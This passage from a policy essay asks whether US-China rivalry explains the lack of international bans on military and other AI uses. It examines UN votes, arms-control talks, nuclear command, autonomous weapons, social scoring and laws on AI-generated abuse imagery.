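Optimists can point to earlier cases in which a limited agreement preceded a broader one. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later. The joint US–China climate announcement of 2014 probably helped produce the Paris Agreement. George Chen, a consultant whom Sedensky quotes, thinks an AI notification mechanism would set a precedent for other countries. The AI discussions have also widened from nuclear launch in 2024 to major military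 actions in 2026, and the Trump administration eventually resumed a dialogue it had let lapse.

These precedents are weaker than they look. Test-ban negotiations had been under way for nearly five years when the hotline was agreed in June 1963, so the hotline accompanied the treaty more than it led to it. The US–China hotlines of 1998 and 2008 are closer precedents, and no arms control treaty between the two countries followed either one. It is also doubtful that the subject has widened, because only one government has reported it so far.

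On a sceptical reading, the two governments promised only what they were already doing. This fits the nuclear statement well and probably fits the military understanding too, at least in its weaker versions. A 2012 Pentagon directive required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and China's 2021 position paper asked for human control. Neither government is known to have planned to launch a major operation without a human decision. Kratsios and Trump both said publicly that they would not let the talks become regulation, which makes it unlikely that Washington saw them as the beginning of a treaty.

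The sceptical reading fits the incident channel less well, because candid warnings would be new. It would be good evidence of real change if either government used the channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other had not already discovered, and evidence against it if the channel were used only to complain about the other side's hackers.

On balance, the record up to December 2026 supports the sceptics about prohibitions but leaves the question of crisis management open. It also gives some reason to doubt that mistrust is what prevents a ban. According to Wang Yi, the two presidents had held three in-person meetings and five phone talks by late September, and both praised the relationship. If poor relations had been the main obstacle, this improvement should have produced somewhat firmer commitments on AI, but only the number of conversations increased. A defender of the security-dilemma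 account could answer that friendly summits do not remove the underlying rivalry, which the November chip restrictions had just shown, and that a few good months are too short a test.

That answer works for a limit on frontier AI but less well for the nuclear statement, which both governments had confirmed and neither had withdrawn by 2026.

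## AI prohibitions that would have cost little and were still not agreed

If fear of falling behind were the only reason governments had not agreed on AI red lines, they should at least have banned the uses of AI that give nobody an advantage. Bans on letting software order a nuclear strike or using it to rate citizens on their conduct would leave the United States and China about as strong as before. In the worked example of the security dilemma, a government needed only 9% confidence in its rival to accept such a ban. Yet neither ban had become a treaty by December 2026. Either something other than competition prevented agreement, or these bans have larger drawbacks than they appear to.

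### Judging the cost before looking at the result

An analyst may infer from a ban's failure that someone stood to lose something from it, but this reasoning makes the race explanation impossible to disprove. The estimate of those losses therefore has to come from evidence that existed before anyone refused.

The best evidence that a government would give up little by agreeing to a prohibition is that its own law already imposes it. The harm a rival could do by cheating also matters, because it makes it dangerous to hold back alone. A treaty also needs to add something to domestic law, or governments may ignore it simply because it is pointless.

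| | Already forbidden at home? | Harm from a rival that cheats | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI launching nuclear weapons** | Largely, in American policy; China has made a political commitment | Small, since the cheat mainly endangers itself | Reassurance in a crisis |
| **AI-generated images of child sexual abuse** | Mostly, in both countries | None to national security | Police cooperation across borders |
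| **Social scoring** | In the EU, but not in American federal law or in China | None to national security | Little for foreigners |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No | Large in a war | A great deal |

The first three bans would do little to reduce a country's power relative to its rivals, which is the only kind of loss that matters to the race explanation. Governments may still lose a lot in other ways. For example, a government that wants to watch its own citizens closely would lose something by giving up social scoring, even though no foreign rival would gain.

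### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, it demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear weapons. The resolution is only a recommendation, even though it uses the word "demands".

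The United States voted against the resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, and China did not support it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted no. Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a year earlier, but the resolution went further than they had promised.

Command and control also includes early warning, which the Biden–Xi statement left out. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A government might want that improvement and still insist that a person decide whether to fire. The resolution does not forbid such software, but a cautious defence ministry could worry about what "control and oversight"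 would come to mean.

The resolution also belongs to a long campaign for disarmament. The text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody will use them. Nuclear powers usually refuse to endorse such statements. The voting figures suggest that this mattered, since other nuclear resolutions from the same session, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, met much more outright opposition:

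| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 119 | 45 | 12 |
| Convention banning the use of nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |

The three resolutions had almost the same number of supporters. Dozens of governments that vote against banning nuclear weapons seem to have abstained on AI, which suggests that they did not strongly object to human control but disliked the rest of the text.

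Britain and France are the most informative cases because both promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and neither is competing with China for supremacy in AI. They still withheld their support from the resolution and joined the United States and Russia in asking for recorded votes. Their refusal is hard to blame on the AI race and fits better with an old reluctance among nuclear powers to let other countries make rules for their arsenals. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists the divide between nuclear powers and other countries as one of three limits on the resolution, along with rivalry and uneven commitments.

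On 4 December 2026 the 75 members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a similar appeal at their first review conference. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty's members could hardly have set an example by agreeing not to connect nuclear weapons to AI, because they have already given up nuclear weapons.

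US and Chinese support has also declined at REAIM, a separate series of summits on military AI. Both countries endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a document calling for human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

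The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, was well placed to know other ministers' concerns. He said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. But none of these documents had legal force, and a country that signed could have continued every weapons programme it had. Fear of being cheated explains a refusal to disarm much better than a refusal to sign a list of principles.

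The American position also changed faster than the rivalry did. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips when it signed in The Hague and Seoul, but a new administration had taken office by the time of A Coruña.

None of these episodes tested the least demanding version of the ban, a treaty that said only that a human must decide to launch. No government had put such a text to a vote. A treaty that relied on the phrase "human control" alone would require very little of governments, but each country could decide what the phrase meant. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A safeguard might require, for example, that two officers confirm a warning using data that no AI system has processed. Such a rule would be meaningful, but a government that wanted to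 prove its compliance would have to reveal how its warning system works, a moderate burden that a vague ban would not impose.

### AI-generated images of child sexual abuse

No government gains power over another by letting people use AI to generate images of child abuse. If US–China rivalry were the only obstacle to AI prohibitions, a ban on generating them should have been the easiest to agree on.

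Governments had largely agreed to prohibit AI-generated sexual images of children before generative AI existed. An optional protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 2000, requires its members to criminalize producing or distributing child pornography, which it defines as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity. More than 170 countries have joined the protocol, and the United States and China both ratified it in 2002. An AI-generated image of an actual child seems to fall within that definition.

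The protocol comes closest to being an exception to the claim that no treaty prohibits any use of AI worldwide. It falls short because it does not mention AI, some countries have not joined it, and not all its members apply it to images of children who do not exist. In 2019 the UN committee that monitors the protocol urged members to cover such images, but its guidelines are not binding.

Two other treaties deal with the problem of invented children, and both let governments opt out:

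- The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, from 2001, covers realistic images of minors, but members may decline to apply that part. The United States joined in 2006 and reserved the right to apply it only as far as the American constitution allows. China is not a member.
- The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, lets members limit the crime to images of real people. China signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign then.

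The American reservation stems from a 2002 Supreme Court ruling. The Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that merely appeared to show minors, holding that it restricted too much lawful speech. The next year Congress passed a narrower law against images that are legally obscene. An American president could not override the ruling by signing a treaty, so any worldwide ban would need an exception or a reservation for the United States. China, which prohibits making or distributing pornography of any kind, would have much less difficulty accepting a ban. The main remaining gap in the treaties therefore comes from American free-speech law and predates talk of an AI race by years.

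The existing treaties on child sexual abuse images also cover the images and the people who make or share them, but not the software that generates them. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to outlaw AI tools designed to generate such images. A treaty could do the same with almost no effect on legitimate developers. Banning every model *capable* of producing the images would restrict developers much more, because it might end open-weight releases. A strict ban on models that help bioterrorists might do the same.

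Governments mostly thought existing law was sufficient, and no serious proposal for an AI-specific treaty reached the two powers, so the lack of a new treaty here is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. If anything, the older treaties support the view that rivals agree where a problem crosses borders. Police in one country need help from another to trace people who share these images, so every government has a reason to want the same act to be a crime elsewhere.

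### Social scoring

China accepted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but the United States was not a member at the time. It had left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023, and was due to leave again at the end of 2026.

Beijing's assent to the recommendation is weaker evidence than it seems, since the text has no legal force and does not define social scoring. China's social credit system is mostly a collection of blacklists and company records, not the single score for each citizen that many foreigners assume. The best-known blacklist names people who have ignored court judgments and can stop them from buying plane tickets. Most of the system needs no AI. Chinese officials can therefore say they oppose social scoring and see no reason to change anything.

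A treaty would have to define social scoring. Human-rights groups would call the treaty worthless if its definition left out the Chinese blacklists, but Beijing would probably refuse one that covered them. A broad definition could also cause trouble in the United States, where lenders, insurers and online platforms routinely rate people. The EU's AI Act tries to solve this by banning scores that lead to disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in a part of life unrelated to the original data. A bank may still use a person's repayment record to decide on another loan.

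The negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention has been the one good opportunity to see whether governments would write a binding ban without China. In 2021 a committee preparing the convention suggested that negotiators consider a moratorium or ban on some applications, such as AI-based social scoring that decides access to essential services. The finished convention does not ban such scoring and only requires each member to assess whether it needs a ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights.

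China did not take part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention. The participants were European states and others such as the United States, Canada and Japan, most of them American allies. Several had criticised Chinese social scoring, and the EU was writing a ban on it into its own law at the time. One of the main disputes was over how far the convention should apply to private companies. The United States and some others wanted each government to decide this for itself.

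A ban on denying people welfare because of a social score would not have slowed any American laboratory. Washington's wish to keep its companies free to compete with Chinese ones may explain its position on the convention's general obligations, but it does not explain the lack of such a ban. The governments seem to have preferred a treaty that many countries could join to one with firm prohibitions. They also had little to gain from a ban abroad, since European law protects Germans from social scoring in Germany, whatever Canada or Japan allows. On the overlap view, governments would leave this kind of ban to domestic law.

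### Autonomous weapons

A ban on autonomous weapons would require countries to give up much more. Armies want drones that can keep operating when the enemy jams their radio links, and a country that gave them up alone could lose battles. If the race explanation is right, attempts to agree on such a ban should fail, and so far they have.

Most governments support at least discussing a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. When a committee of the Assembly voted on the first such resolution in 2023, the United States supported it and China abstained.

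The detailed talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 128-member treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

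The UN talks on AI weapons ended on 21 November with a promise from members to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, as Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, but campaigners said it meant two more years of delay.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, and to a lesser extent the United States. *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (Euronews, 2026) also singled out Russia as the talks neared their end. Russia was fighting a war in which both sides used large numbers of drones. Rivalry between great powers clearly played a part in this failure, but the US–China rivalry was probably not the most important one, because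 Russia could have blocked a decision even if Washington and Beijing had been on good terms.

The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, because the governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did with landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. They have hesitated because a treaty without the main military powers might change very little, a risk the nuclear ban treaty illustrates.

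China's position contains a cheap ban inside the expensive one. In a 2022 paper for the convention, Beijing said that the world should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it described them by five features:

- They are lethal.
- No human controls them at any point during their mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the circumstances or the target.
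- They learn on their own and develop in ways that humans did not expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a prohibition would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, because commanders have no use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that might kill their own troops. A drone that selected and killed soldiers by itself would be allowed if its operator could call it back.

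The race explanation does not account for US reluctance to accept a weapons ban based on China's narrow definition, because the United States would have lost nothing if China had cheated. Washington has generally argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and has preferred voluntary principles to a treaty. Many supporters of a ban also dislike the Chinese definition, because a treaty that outlawed only absurd weapons might seem to approve of all the others. A ban can therefore fail because it restricts too little to satisfy those who want strong rules, while those who want no rules have no need of it.

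### Refusing a harmless rule for fear of the next one

In 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, having supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution placed almost no constraints on the country, since it set no limits on weapons and mainly arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked starting down the path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

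According to the precedent argument, a government refuses a harmless rule because accepting it would make the next rule harder to refuse. Once states have agreed that an international body may forbid one use of AI, they will have a secretariat, annual meetings and diplomats whose job is to propose more prohibitions.

The reasoning is coherent, and it can lead a government to reject almost any ban. In an invented example, suppose a ban on AI launch decisions would give a government a benefit of 2 and a direct loss of 0.1, for a net gain of 1.9. Suppose also that signing would raise the chance of a later limit on frontier AI by ten percentage points, and that the government would count such a limit as a loss of 30. The expected loss from that added risk is 3, which is more than the gain, so the government should refuse even if it is certain that its rival would comply. It would sign only if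 it thought the increase was less than about six percentage points.

That figure of 30 may or may not reflect rivalry with China. If the government fears a limit on frontier AI because China would break it and pull ahead, the precedent argument is an indirect form of the race argument. Klare reads the American vote roughly this way, as consistent with Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance. But a government that disliked international regulation for its own sake might assign the same figure without considering any rival.

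American votes on other subjects suggest that the administration objected to a wide range of UN texts, not only those on AI. In the 2025 session, the United States requested recorded votes on two resolutions that could not have helped China in AI. One, about respecting environmental standards in disarmament agreements, passed 178 to 1 with 2 abstentions. The other, about the work of a UN committee on security in Central Africa, passed 171 to 1. No other country requested those votes, so the single vote against was almost certainly American each time.

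The vote on the military AI resolution is further evidence. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed. China did not oppose it or abstain, which should have been fairly reassuring to Washington if its main fear had been that China would stay outside the rules.

The United States also did not sign the Paris Declaration of November 2026. China had not signed it, so the US government could not have been worried about China breaking its promises. American officials might have worried that the declaration would slow leading American companies while Chinese ones continued, but several of those American companies had accepted the commitments themselves, so the government's signature would have made little difference to their speed.

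The precedent argument fits China less well, since Beijing wants the UN to play the main role in governing AI. Its reluctance is more selective and is strongest when a text concerns nuclear weapons. Beijing may fear that accepting such a text would set a different precedent, with other countries starting to ask how its nuclear forces work.

Other governments also judge a text by who wrote it. In late November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft on governing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. The draft left out military uses and included a statement that human rights should be protected throughout the life of an AI system. The United States and the EU still objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance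 draft after divided vote* (2026). In 2024 the Assembly had adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The Russian draft shows that a proposal can become controversial for reasons unrelated to the burden of compliance, though it does not show that the US–China rivalry had worsened.

### "Cheap today, costly tomorrow"

People who think US–China rivalry explains the lack of prohibitions can reasonably reply that governments consider the disadvantages of a ban over its whole life. The Soviet Union became more interested in biological weapons after it had agreed to give them up. A country that renounced automated nuclear retaliation in 2026 might regret it in 2035, if by then a rival could kill its leaders in a surprise attack and a reliable AI system could have retaliated in their place.

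In the worked example's low-cost ban, lone restraint was worth 1.9 and racing together 2. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ban will become burdensome, making lone restraint worth nothing. Lone restraint is then worth 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52 on average. The government loses 0.48 by holding back alone, and still gains 1 by complying with a rival that complies. It therefore needs to be about 32% confident (0.48/1.48) that its rival will comply, instead of 9%.

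That increase could stop a distrustful government from signing, but treaties usually let members leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice. If the right to withdraw removed three-quarters of the future loss, the confidence needed would fall to about 16%. A government worried about future losses should therefore ask for a short notice period or an expiry date. None of the stated American objections to the 2025 resolution on military AI concerned how long a commitment would last.

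The reply also applies much better to some bans than to others. It is plausible for nuclear launch and obviously true of autonomous weapons, but no technical advance will make images of child abuse a source of national power. Social scoring might become more useful to a government that wanted to predict unrest, but it would strengthen that government's control at home and have little effect on a foreign rival.

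### "Distrust spreads"

The other reply is that rivalry can block a ban even when it does not make the ban dangerous. Officials who have spent years looking for Chinese tricks may suspect one in a harmless text, and a politician who signs anything with Beijing can expect attacks at home. Diplomats also have limited time and may spend it all on tariffs and Taiwan.

Distrust between China and the United States would explain why no one drafted a launch treaty after the 2024 statement, even though both governments accepted its principle. China suspended climate and drug talks in 2022 because of a quarrel over Taiwan, and American lobbyists have attacked politicians merely for appearing with Chinese scientists.

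Distrust between the United States and China did not spread to every subject. The HFC treaty survived the same quarrel, with votes from senators who were hostile to China, and in 2026 the two governments kept talking about AI safety while Washington tightened its chip controls. Perhaps distrust spreads only to subjects that officials already connect with national security. That narrower explanation is reasonable and would include AI, but it covers fewer cases. It does not explain why a convention among American allies lacks a ban on social scoring.

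### Whether the race explanation can still be wrong

If the two replies are used without limits, the explanation fits every result, so it can't be refuted or used to predict which bans states will agree to. When states fail to agree on a ban that requires a large sacrifice, the failure can be attributed to that sacrifice. When the ban requires only a small one, one can say that officials feared a larger sacrifice later or, if that is implausible, that distrust spread from elsewhere. When states do agree on a ban, one can say that the sacrifice must have been small enough.

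The replies become testable again if their supporters say in advance what each would lead us to observe:

| If the real obstacle is... | Then we should see... | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of future cost | Governments asking for expiry dates or easy withdrawal, and objecting most to bans with possible military uses | No sign of the first; some support for the second in the talks on autonomous weapons |
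| Distrust spreading from other disputes | Firmer commitments when relations improve, and American willingness to sign texts without China | Little support in 2026, when summits multiplied but the United States also stayed out of the Paris Declaration |
| Precedent | Opposition even to texts that impose nothing, whoever else signs | Strong for the United States since 2025, weak for China |
| Nuclear powers protecting their freedom of action | British and French reluctance as well as American and Chinese | Strong for nuclear command |
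| Existing law or lack of interest | No serious proposal for a new treaty | Strong for abuse images, fairly strong for social scoring |

The evidence in the table is uneven. Governments do not always give their real reasons, and an official who feared China might cite sovereignty because it sounded more dignified. Relations between the two countries had also been better for less than a year. Still, the evidence goes against the claim that fear of losing a race was the only obstacle to these bans. Rivalry may still have made both governments less willing to spend effort on a ban they had no strong reason to oppose.

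A short treaty on nuclear launch would be the best way to test that weaker claim. It could require a human order for any launch, exempt early-warning software, omit disarmament, and let members withdraw on six months' notice. Those terms would remove most objections unrelated to rivalry. If Britain and France accepted the text while Washington and Beijing each refused to sign before the other, distrust between the two would be the natural explanation. Rivalry would be a poor explanation if Washington refused even after Beijing had signed, because it did not want any international rule on AI.
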